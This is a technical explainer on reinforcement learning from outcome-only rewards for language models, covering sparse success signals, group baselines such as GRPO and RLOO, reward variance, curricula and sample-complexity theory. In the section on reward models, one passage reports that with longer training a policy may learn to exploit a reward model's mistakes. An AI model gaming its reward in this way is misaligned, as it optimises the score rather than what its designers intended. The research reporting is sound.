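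If a system succeeds once in 38,000 episodes, enough episodes will reveal a signal, but if its success rate is zero, no number of episodes helps. The two cases are hard to tell apart during training. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave two language models 50 attempts at each of 1,000 math problems. The smaller model never solved 34% of them, and the larger one never solved 25.8%. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would also fail 50 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the models could probably have solved some of these problems with more attempts. The figures are provisional because a September 2025 notice on the preprint warns of an issue that may change its results.

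### Groups with identical rewards

Many training methods for language models have the model attempt each problem several times, then make attempts that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If every attempt gets the same reward, they all equal the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that this happens with any baseline computed from the group.

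If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of N attempts has mixed results is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

which is highest at p = 0.5, as *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) notes. With a 1% success rate and 16 attempts, all of them fail 85% of the time. With a 99% success rate, all of them succeed 85% of the time. That also produces no update, but by then the policy has little left to learn.

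One response is to penalize failures, so that a group with no successes still produces an update. Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, objects that this can only push the policy away from failures it has already produced, not towards a success. On a long task there are usually far more ways to fail than to succeed, so ruling out a few failures helps little.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two training methods over time and found that performance was lower when the model failed every attempt at a larger share of the problems. This is only a correlation, and weaker models naturally fail more often.

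Other methods try to reduce the computation used on uninformative groups. *Selective Rollout* describes two of them, DAPO and GRESO. DAPO drops groups with identical rewards and replaces them with new problems, but only after generating the attempts. GRESO uses results from earlier in training to predict which problems to skip. Zhang and colleagues' method starts with four to eight attempts and generates the rest only if the first results are mixed. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only problems of intermediate difficulty. Filtering saves computing time, but it produces no signal on problems the model cannot solve.

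### A signal as strong as the number of successes

Under plain REINFORCE, a failed attempt with a reward of zero contributes nothing to the gradient. If each step has only one right choice, every successful attempt contains the same choices and contributes the same vector. Let g be its length and P the probability that an attempt succeeds. The mean gradient then has length P·g, and the average squared length of a one-episode estimate is P·g². Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a variance of P·(1 − P)·g². For the average of N attempts, this gives

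signal-to-noise ratio = (P·g)² / (P·(1 − P)·g²/N) = N·P/(1 − P)

When successes are rare, this is roughly N·P, the expected number of successes in the batch.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, prove a similar result for a learner that subtracts its average reward as a baseline. They consider parameters that affect only one step of the task. Let a be the probability that everything before this step is right, and q the probability that the step itself is then right. An attempt that has already gone wrong contributes nothing to the gradient for these parameters. Otherwise, there are three possibilities: the step is wrong, the step is right but a later one is wrong, or everything is right. Adding up the squared contributions of all three gives

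signal-to-noise ratio = N·P·(1 − q) / [(1 − q) + P·(a·q − 3(1 − q))]

If P is very small, the second term in the square brackets is negligible and the ratio is again about N·P. The average reward is already close to zero, so the baseline makes almost no difference here, although it helped a lot in the earlier task with a hundred choices.

For the 100-step task, a batch would need about 38,000 attempts to achieve half the improvement of a noiseless update. Larger batches cannot make up for how small the noiseless improvement is, since it shrinks with the square of P. If the curvature stays the same, going from 20 steps to 100 makes that improvement about 21 million times smaller.

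Some papers square the signal-to-noise ratio and others don't. Motwani and colleagues divide the squared length of the mean gradient by the variance, which for a single episode is one over the noise scale. Fu and colleagues and *Drowning in Routine* (2026) divide the length by the standard deviation. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the squared ratio shrinks as p^n, while Fu and colleagues find that the unsquared ratio shrinks as p^(n/2). For the 100-step task, the squared ratio per attempt is about 1 in 38,000 and the unsquared ratio about 1 in 194, but the number of attempts needed is the same.

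### Why rewards have to differ

In the economic model, variance in pay is purely a cost, but a learner needs some variance in its reward. Since the X's in the REINFORCE formula average to zero, the mean gradient is the covariance between the reward and the sum of the X's, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. With the bound C·H on the average squared length of that sum, this gives

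squared length of the mean gradient ≤ C·H · Var(R)

Low reward variance therefore means a small gradient. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that it also means slow learning. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. They average the reward variance over the training prompts and show that the time for expected reward to rise by any fixed amount is

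time ≥ constant · (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The constant depends on the size of the rise, the maximum length of an answer, how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point, and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters.

A small gradient at the start would not prove this by itself, because the gradient might grow quickly once the parameters began to move. Razin and colleagues rule that out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small, so the objective stays flat near the starting point.

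The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so its result does not depend on sampling noise. A learner with unlimited attempts per update would still learn slowly. Razin and colleagues therefore warn against confusing reward variance with gradient variance.

A policy can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model. Accuracy means the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart it scores them. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three answers in the same order as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, Razin and colleagues prove that learning can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because it has to separate the scores of the answers that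 policy tends to give.

Multiplying every score by ten would raise the reward variance a hundredfold but leave the noise scale unchanged. In preliminary experiments, such scaling did not change the results.

The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using six reward models on the same scale. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for people's true preferences. Five had learned from different mixes of answer pairs, and the sixth ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had correlations of −0.76 and −0.28 with the same two increases.

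Razin and colleagues tested only six reward models and designed one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of training passes, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward, which had lower variance. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect model and may fall, as the policy learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

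High reward variance doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. Rewards assigned by coin toss vary a lot, but a model can't learn anything from them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a less obvious example, in which a model must combine several intermediate steps to work out whether a count is odd or even. Any wrong combination still gives the right answer half the time, and getting one more step right doesn't improve those odds until all the steps are right. The reward varies a lot, but the model can't use it to tell which steps to keep.

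### What a fraction of a bit can teach

Information theory gives another measure of how much an episode can teach. A result is more informative when it is harder to predict. For a pass/fail result with success rate p, the average information in bits is

−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This peaks at one bit when the success rate is 50%. The table compares it with the two earlier measures, using the plain REINFORCE formula for the noise.

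| Success rate | Attempts at which signal equals noise | Groups of 16 with identical rewards | Bits per attempt, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.003% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 19% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 99 | 85% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 98.4% | 0.011 |
| 1 in 38,000 | 38,000 | 99.96% | 0.0004 |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares learning from outcome-only rewards with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. It estimates that pre-training supplies about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. In October 2025, an attempt at one of the hardest tasks models could solve half the time might have taken a million tokens, and its result supplied one bit. That is on the order of a millionth as much information per unit of computing.

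These are upper limits, and a learner may absorb much less in either case. The bits from pre-training are also partly about details such as the exact wording of hasty internet comments, which is of little use for most tasks, while the result of an episode indicates whether the model did what the designer wanted. Pre-training has already taught the model the language and often much of the subject, so a few bits about the right objective may be enough to improve it quickly.

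This answer seems good for a model that sometimes succeeds, and it helps explain why reinforcement learning works as well as it does. It does not help a model that always fails, because a result that is certain in advance carries no information about any objective.

### Easier tasks

A designer can change the reward to give partial credit for progress. The simplest remedy that keeps the reward unchanged is to add tasks that the policy can already solve some of the time.

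Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a search problem. A small language model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, with ten branches of ten points each. The model never succeeded, even when trained with plain reinforcement learning or with three methods intended for rare rewards. Two of these methods score each intermediate step by how often further attempts from that step succeed. When the model being trained made those attempts, they all failed, so every step got the same low score.

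The model did learn the hard problem when half of the training examples were easier graphs with five branches of five points each. Other easy examples didn't help. When the easy graphs had two branches, the model often explored only two branches before answering, even when there were ten. When their paths had only two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Easy examples apparently help only if they require the same skill as the hard ones.

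*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves that whether a policy learns at all can depend on easy examples. Each problem in the paper has two separate chains of n points and a starting point on one of them. The policy moves from point to point until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if that is the chain it started on. At the start of training, it has a slight preference for moving forward but sometimes jumps to the other chain.

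If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few steps of the end, the policy learns to move forward reliably in a time that grows as n², and can then solve problems from any starting point. But if every problem starts more than some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the policy's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

A policy that jumps between the chains succeeds about half the time by ending up on the right one, so its reward variance is close to the maximum. The obstacle is that when the policy starts far from the end, becoming slightly more likely to move forward barely changes where it finishes. When it starts one or two steps from the end, the same improvement noticeably raises its success rate.

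The proof covers a simplified one-layer network trained with exact gradients. It also requires that the training set contain no problems of intermediate difficulty, although learning succeeded with such problems in experiments. Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

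| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on the hardest problems had stopped improving, so more training would probably not have closed the gap. Easy examples still helped substantially in another experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed. Training on very easy problems alone did not work. Since 52.9% is far from zero, the experiment supports using easy examples but doesn't test whether they can help a model that never succeeds.

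### Curricula and better starting models

A curriculum presents tasks from easiest to hardest. In Motwani and colleagues' theory, the policy first trains on one-step tasks and moves to tasks one step longer only when it has nearly mastered the current length. To succeed on 50% of 100-step tasks, it must get each step right about 99.3% of the time. Since earlier steps rarely fail, most attempts reach the step the policy is learning. The required batch size then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. This assumes that the policy does not forget earlier steps and that the gradient for each step does not shrink too quickly as the policy masters it.

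To test this, they chained school-level math problems together so that each answer fed into the next problem. Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 39% of five-problem chains, but it solved only 3.6%, probably because keeping track of earlier results is a separate skill. Training on chains of gradually increasing length raised its accuracy on five-problem chains to 9.8%. With the same amount of compute, accuracy on these chains was 1.5% after training only on five-problem chains and 3.9% after training only on single problems.

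Training on a uniform mix of all five lengths gave the worst results. The model solved no five-problem chains, and its accuracy on two-problem chains fell from 35% to 13%. This is hard to reconcile with the success of mixed training in Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments. The theory in *H1* predicts that mixed training is slower than a curriculum by a factor of about the number of steps, but not that it makes the model worse, so the mixed run may have had some other problem.

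A mix of easier and harder tasks can also act as a curriculum without anyone ordering the tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds that when difficulty rises smoothly across the training set, progress on easier tasks makes slightly harder ones learnable. Large gaps in difficulty lead to long plateaus followed by sudden jumps.

The remaining option is to improve the policy before or during reinforcement learning, for instance by training it to imitate worked solutions. Ding does this temporarily. Whenever a model fails all 16 attempts at a problem, a small add-on to the model trains briefly on the worked solution, and the model tries again with the add-on in place. Successful attempts then replace some of the failures in the batch, and the add-on is discarded. This produced a usable signal for about 43% of the groups in which every attempt had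 failed. It also raised the average score by 3.8 percentage points over the same training without the add-on, measured across four math benchmarks with four different limits on the number of attempts. The method needs a worked solution for every such problem, whereas training on outcome rewards alone does not.

A model trained too long on worked solutions before reinforcement learning may give nearly the same answer every time, which leaves little variation for reinforcement learning to use. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups of sampled answers produced no gradient at the worst point of training.

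## Whether seeing only the total makes learning harder in principle

REINFORCE gives every action in an episode the same credit, so part of its inefficiency may come from the method rather than the outcome reward. Theorists separate the two by studying sample complexity, the number of episodes a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. An upper bound is a number of episodes with which some method succeeds, and a lower bound is a number below which no method can always succeed.

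In the earlier task with a hundred yes/no choices, REINFORCE without a baseline has to average 10,099 episodes before the signal in one update matches the noise. The method wastes information, because a hundred sufficiently varied episodes are enough to determine every right answer. The learner knows what it chose and what fraction it got right, so each episode gives an equation whose only unknowns are the hundred right answers. A hundred such equations can be solved for all of them.

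### Recovering step rewards from totals

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, turned this idea into a general method. The learner sees which actions it took in which states, and the total reward. If each action in each state has its own average reward, the expected total is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by the number of times the learner took that action in that state. When the rewards are noisy, least-squares regression finds the averages that best fit the observed totals.

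Their bounds concern regret, the reward a learner loses over K episodes compared with always using the best policy. If the learner already knows how actions change the state, the best of these bounds grows as S·A·H·√K, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as 1/√K, even though the learner never sees the reward for any single step.

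Regression can still work when the reward is pass/fail instead of a sum. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that the log-odds of success are a weighted sum of known features of the episode. Regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes and polynomially with H. The bound also contains a factor that is at least 1/√(p(1 − p)) for every trajectory the learner could produce, where p is that trajectory's success rate, so the bound becomes very large if some trajectories almost never succeed. The log-odds assumption excludes tasks in which one mistake makes success impossible.

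### Coverage of steps and coverage of whole episodes

An offline learner works only with episodes already collected. Its success depends on coverage, which is how well the data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. To measure coverage, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, divide how often a policy takes each action in each state by how often the policy that collected the data did so. C is the largest of these ratios, so a lower C means better coverage.

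Suppose coin tosses decided all hundred choices in the data, and the state at each step is just the step number. Each of the best policy's choices then has a probability of 1/2 in the data, so C is 2. But the best policy's full sequence of choices has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the same ratio for whole trajectories is about 10³⁰.

An outcome reward grades whole trajectories, so it might seem to require coverage of whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of states and actions is enough. Their method fits step rewards to the totals in half of the data, uses the fitted rewards to label every step in the other half, and then runs any offline algorithm that expects step rewards. For any policy, the fitted rewards predict the expected total with an error of at most

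constant · H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of episodes used for fitting, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions the learner considers, one of which must be the true one. The bound fails with probability at most δ. Rewards are scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.

Going from a thousand candidates to a million only about doubles the number of episodes needed, because |R| appears inside a logarithm. The horizon matters more, because n must grow in proportion to H³·C for a fixed error. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the required episodes by eight.

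This version needs good coverage of every policy the offline algorithm might choose. Jia and colleagues also give a more cautious version, which fits a separate reward function for each policy and needs coverage only of the best policy.

### Why errors cannot hide by cancelling out

Fitting only the totals seems to let errors at individual steps go undetected. For example, the fitted rewards might be 0.3 too high at an early step and 0.3 too low at a later one. The fitted totals would still match the data, but a new policy that takes the early step and avoids the later one would seem 0.3 better than it is.

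The Markov property closes this loophole. It means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. Take a state in the middle of the task that the data visit often. Episodes reach it by various routes and leave it by various routes, and once an episode is in that state, the route in has no influence on the route out. The errors from before and after the state are then independent, so their variances add up:

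Var(total error | state) = Var(error before | state) + Var(error after | state)

If the fitted totals are accurate, the left side is close to zero, and so is each term on the right. In the example, some episodes would include the early step but then follow a route without the later one. Their fitted totals would be 0.3 too high, and the regression would correct the fit.

Errors can still cancel if the estimate for every route into the state is 0.3 too high and the estimate for every route out is 0.3 too low. This does no harm, because a new policy that passes through the state picks up both errors, and they cancel again.

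The same reasoning applies at each well-visited state, so a new policy that stays among such states has a total error near zero. The policy may also enter states that are rare in the data, but at most C times as often as they occur there. Jia and colleagues show that moving from the data to the new policy multiplies the average squared error of the total by at most about H³·C. The square root of this factor gives the H^(3/2) and the √C in their bound.

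### When the state is the whole text

The argument works only if different routes can lead to the same state. When a language model writes token by token, the state is everything it has written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. As Jia and colleagues note, the last state contains the whole trajectory, so coverage of states and actions is no easier than coverage of whole trajectories. In the coin-toss example, C rises from 2 to 2¹⁰⁰ if the state records all earlier choices.

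C can still be manageable for a model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose the target policy produces only the model's successful answers, in the same relative proportions as the model. If the model succeeds with probability P, the target policy gives each of those answers 1/P times as often as the model does, so C is 1/P. C is therefore 100 for a success rate of 1%, but about 38,000 for the earlier 100-step task with 90% accuracy per step.

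### Sums and all-or-nothing outcomes

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out what the missing step rewards cost an offline learner. They allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so the total can reach H, and the learner sees one number per episode that is correct on average. Their algorithm needs about H⁴·C/ε² episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε² in general, apart from logarithmic factors. For learners that see every step's reward, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². Seeing only the total therefore costs one extra factor of H, or roughly a hundredfold for a hundred steps. (Their H⁴ is not directly comparable with the H³ of Jia and colleagues, who limit the whole total to 1.)

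Their hardest case has one state per step, two actions and good coverage, and the same action always leads to the same next state. The extra factor therefore comes from adding H rewards into one number, and it also depends on noise in that number. In the task with a hundred choices, the totals are exact, so about a hundred episodes are enough.

Learning can take far more data when the outcome is 1 only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that an offline learner may then need on the order of 2^H episodes, even if C is at most 2. In the pass/fail version of the task with a hundred choices, only about one sequence in 10³⁰ earns a reward, so almost all outcomes in coin-toss data would be zero. If each choice were graded separately, a single episode would reveal all the right answers, because a wrong choice means the other option is right. REINFORCE already faced exponential noise on this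 task, and the theorem shows that a better method would still need exponentially many episodes of such data.

This is consistent with the result of Jia and colleagues. A pass/fail reward can be written as a sum of step rewards only if the state includes whether the learner has already made a mistake. When the data come from choosing actions by coin toss, only one in 2^H episodes on average reaches the end without a mistake, so C is also exponential in H.

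### Learners that have to explore

An online learner chooses its own episodes, so it must create its own coverage. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) use the lowest C that any possible dataset could achieve for all the policies under consideration, which depends on the task and not on a particular dataset. They prove that about C·H³/ε² episodes are enough, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. This is about H times the bound for a comparable algorithm that sees every step's reward.

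Their algorithm considers reward functions together with value functions, which estimate future reward. It picks the pair that predicts the highest expected reward while still fitting the totals so far, and tries the matching policy. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail, as Chen and colleagues show with a two-step example in which only the second choice matters:

| | True rewards | Wrong guess |
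|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Step 2, option A | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Step 2, option B | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Total with A | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Total with B | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A learner that starts with the wrong guess chooses B and receives 0.39, as it expected, so it keeps choosing B and never discovers that A is better. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues tries A, because the true rewards also fit every total seen so far and would give A a higher total.

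### A total that hides the useful part

Chen and colleagues also construct a task with only two steps in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse than step rewards. The task hides a direction v in d-dimensional space. The learner picks a direction a from a long list, which includes v, and its pick determines the next state. Let a·v measure how close the guess is, with a value of 1 if it is exactly right. The average rewards are

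step 1: (1/3) · [1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − b)]

step 2: (1/3) · [1 − a·v]

The a·v terms cancel when the two rewards are added, which leaves

total: 2/3 + (1/3) · max(0, a·v − b)

The proof sets b to 2/3 and spaces out the directions in the list so that a·v exceeds b only when a is v. Every wrong guess earns 0.667 on average, however close it is, and the right one earns 0.778. A learner that sees only the total has to try the directions more or less one at a time. The list can contain 1.5^(d/2) directions, or about 640 million when d is 100.

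With step rewards, the second reward falls steadily as the guess gets closer to v, so even a wrong guess gives information about v. If there were no noise, d different guesses would be enough to work out v. With noise, known algorithms need about d²/ε² episodes.

The upper bound of C·H³/ε² still holds here, but each guess leads to its own state, so C is as large as the list. The example rules out any general guarantee that totals are nearly as useful as step rewards when a learner relies on a simple reward formula instead of good coverage. It doesn't show how often totals are much less useful in practice, and a real task would rarely have two rewards that cancel so neatly.

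### Final answers and worked solutions

A related result concerns supervised learning, where the learner studies correct examples instead of receiving rewards for its own attempts. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers an unknown rule that extends a text one token at a time for T steps, where the last token is the answer. The learner sees either only the final answers or every step, and in both cases must predict the final answers to new questions.

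For sets of candidate rules with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps, T, if the examples show every step. With final answers alone, it grows at most in proportion to T, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that essentially any rate between constant and proportional growth can occur.

In their example of proportional growth, each rule has a secret, endless sequence of bits. The rule writes the next bit when it is given the beginning of that sequence, and writes 0 when it is given anything else. Suppose the sequence starts with a hundred zeros and the rule writes a hundred bits per question. The final answer is bit 101 of the sequence if the question is one zero, bit 102 if it is two zeros, and so on up to bit 200 for a hundred zeros. Each final answer reveals only one of these bits, but a single worked solution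 that starts from a hundred zeros reveals them all.

A learner gets more information from worked solutions than from process rewards, because worked solutions contain the correct steps, while process rewards only grade the steps the learner took. It also gets more from final answers than from pass/fail rewards when there are many possible answers, because knowing that one answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one. The finding that hiding the steps makes learning only modestly harder here therefore doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning.

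### Computing time and policy gradients

Jia and colleagues conclude that if process rewards work better in practice, this is probably because of the algorithms and not because outcome rewards lack basic information. The later results support this when the outcome is a sum of contributions from separate steps and many routes lead to the same states. Under those conditions, learning offline from the total takes more data than learning from step rewards, but only by a factor of a modest power of H. A language model trained on a pass/fail reward usually meets neither condition, so the extra data it needs can grow exponentially unless it already succeeds reasonably often.

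Needing only a few episodes may not help much if the learner can't process them in a reasonable time. The best bound of Efroni and colleagues relies on solving a computationally intractable optimization problem. They also give a practical algorithm, but its bound is larger by a factor of √(S·A). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their general algorithm is computationally inefficient. They offer a simpler one for tasks where each action has only one possible consequence, such as text generation without tools. It still has to search all candidate value functions for the best fit, whereas language-model training adjusts parameters by gradient steps.

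For policy gradients, Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes needed may grow exponentially with H when good behaviour is hard to find. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would prevent this.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study policy gradients for a simplified language model where only the last layer is trained. Each question has one correct response of N tokens, with k options for each token. If the model starts with probability α of giving the correct response, a variant of REINFORCE can raise that probability to 1 − ε with a number of graded attempts proportional to 1/α + 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. They prove that no method, with or without a baseline, can do much better in the worst case.

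When the model does no better than guessing among k options for each of N tokens, 1/α is k^N, which is 10²⁰ for ten options and 20 tokens. If the learner can check after each token whether the response is still correct, the sampling needed grows in proportion to N·k, which is 200 here. In the paper's experiment, on questions the model almost never solved at first, the average success rate stayed at zero with outcome rewards but rose with process rewards. Real questions usually have many acceptable answers, which makes a first success more likely than in this calculation.

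Sample complexity also doesn't describe how a policy changes during training. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that policy gradients may need easy examples no matter how many episodes they use. Their two-chain task also has many solutions with almost the same reward, because a model can move back and forth along the correct chain any number of times and still end at the right point. With enough easy examples, policy gradients learned the direct route, although the reward did not favour it.

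## Baselines: comparing a result with what was expected

REINFORCE can subtract a baseline, b, from each result to compare it with what was expected. It then makes the episode's actions more probable if the result was above b and less probable if it was below.

The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action. In any state, the average of the subtracted term b·X over the policy's possible actions a is

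b · Σₐ π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = b · Σₐ ∇π(a)

= b · ∇ Σₐ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. The baseline may depend on the state, the problem or the results of other attempts.

The term b·X averages to zero but rises and falls with R·X, so subtracting it from R·X can reduce noise without changing the average. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. With the best choice of b, the subtraction removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between b·X and R·X.

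### What subtracting one half does

In the task with H yes/no choices, the expected reward is 1/2. The noise scale with this baseline takes three steps:

1. The mean gradient is the same as before, with a squared length of 1/(16H).
2. The sum of the X's always has a squared length of H/4, and the average of (R − 1/2)² is the reward variance, 1/(4H). The average squared length of the estimate is therefore 1/16.
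3. The variance is 1/16 − 1/(16H). Dividing by 1/(16H) gives

noise scale = H − 1

Without the baseline, the variance was H² + H − 1. For a hundred choices, the baseline reduces it from 10,099 to 99, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.995.

With two choices, the baseline reduces the variance of each parameter's change from 5 times its squared average to 1 times. Episodes with one mistake no longer change either parameter, whereas without the baseline they reinforced the mistake. The other half of episodes, with two right or two wrong choices, raise both parameters by 0.25, so the average change is still 0.125.

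The remaining noise comes from the other choices in the episode. In this task R − 1/2 equals the sum of the X's divided by H, if each X stands for its value of +0.5 or −0.5. The update for choice t is therefore

(R − 1/2) · Xₜ = Xₜ²/H + Xₜ · (sum of the other X's)/H

Because Xₜ² is always 1/4, the first term is the same in every episode. The second term is noise that averages to zero and depends on how the other 99 choices turned out. A single baseline for the whole episode can't remove this noise, because every action still gets the same multiplier.

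### The baseline with the least noise

Let S be the sum of the X's. The variance of (R − b)·S is the average of (R − b)²·|S|² minus a term that doesn't depend on b. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[R·|S|²] / E[|S|²] = E[R] + Cov(R, |S|²) / E[|S|²]

The second form, which *DORA* (2026) uses, shows that the mean reward is the best baseline when the reward is unrelated to the squared length of S. This is true of the task above, where |S|² is always H/4.

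The mean reward is far from the best baseline for a policy that makes one choice, gets it right 90% of the time, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. X, the gradient of the choice's log-probability with respect to the logit of the right choice, is 0.1 for a right choice and −0.9 for a wrong one, so X² is 81 times larger for a wrong choice. The best baseline is 0.1, although the mean reward is 0.9, and subtracting the mean makes the variance of the gradient estimate 64 times larger than using no baseline. If the policy makes a hundred such choices and the reward is the fraction it gets right, the best baseline is 0.892, so the mean is nearly optimal.

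Training programs normally use the mean anyway, because calculating |S|² exactly requires a separate gradient for every attempt.

### Estimating the mean from other attempts

The expected reward is rarely known, so the learner has to estimate it. Classical methods train a critic for this purpose, while many language-model methods use the other attempts at the same problem. In RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, the multiplier for attempt k out of N is

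advantageₖ = rₖ − (average reward of the other N − 1 attempts)

The other attempts are independent of attempt k, so this introduces no bias. But an average of a few attempts is itself noisy. In the task with a hundred choices, the noise scale per episode works out as follows:

| Baseline | Noise scale |
|---|---|
| None | 10,099 |
| One other attempt | 200 |
| Average of three others | 133 |
| Average of seven others | 113 |
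| Average of fifteen others | 106 |
| Exact expected reward | 99 |

Comparing a result with even one other attempt removes 98% of the noise here. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that as groups grow, the group average becomes as good a baseline as the true expected reward. They also derive a best group size that depends on the training data and the model but not on the training budget.

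A drawback of large groups is that more attempts at each problem leave fewer problems in a batch of fixed size. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that, for a given baseline, gradient variance is lowest with one attempt per problem. In its experiments, which used baselines computed from separate attempts, eight attempts per problem consistently gave noisier gradients than spreading the same total over more problems.

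GRPO (group relative policy optimization) uses the average of the whole group, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ:

advantageₖ = (rₖ − r̄) / σ

The mean reward r̄ includes attempt k's own reward, so the baseline depends on the action. This error is harmless because rₖ − r̄ is exactly (N − 1)/N times the RLOO advantage. With four attempts, the update points in the same direction but is 25% shorter, which a larger step size corrects.

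Dividing by σ has a more lasting effect. It makes rewards comparable across problems with different reward scales, which pass/fail rewards don't need because they already share a scale. If a fraction p̂ of the attempts succeed, *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives the advantages as √((1 − p̂)/p̂) for a success and −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)) for a failure. A single success in 16 attempts then gets 3.87, compared with 0.94 without the division, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1, compared with 0.5. The division therefore roughly doubles the weight of the harder problem relative to the evenly split one, and does the same for a problem that the model solves 15 times out of 16.

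Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the expected reward rather than the expected reward itself. On a single problem, the two rise together. When progress on one problem reduces success on another, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can change which problem the learner improves on, and larger groups do not correct this. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the division doesn't improve performance and can be left out.

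Discarding groups with identical rewards causes another bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are wrong on average, whether or not they are divided by σ. In a mixed group of two, a success is always 0.5 above the group average. Its true advantage is 0.9 if the model solves the problem 10% of the time and 0.1 if the model solves it 90% of the time. Without the division by σ, this bias doesn't change the direction of the average update over all problems, since the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. But a program that keeps retrying the same problem until the results are mixed gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems.

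### Getting more from a few attempts

If the model makes only two or four attempts at each problem, results on other problems can improve the estimate. The shrinkage baseline, which Zeng and colleagues first released in November 2025, is

b = (1 − λ) · (average of the other attempts at this problem) + λ · (average for the other problems)

with the best weight

λ = ((n − 1)/n) · v/(s + v)

Here n is the number of problems in the batch, v is the noise in a problem's own average, and s is the variance of the true expected rewards across problems. Suppose the model makes four attempts at each problem, and solves half of the problems 25% of the time and the other half 75% of the time. Then v and s are both 0.0625, and λ is about a half. If the other three attempts at a problem all failed, the remaining attempt gets a baseline of 0.25 instead of 0.

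This baseline is a biased estimate of the problem's expected reward, but the gradient is still unbiased because attempt k isn't used to compute its own baseline.

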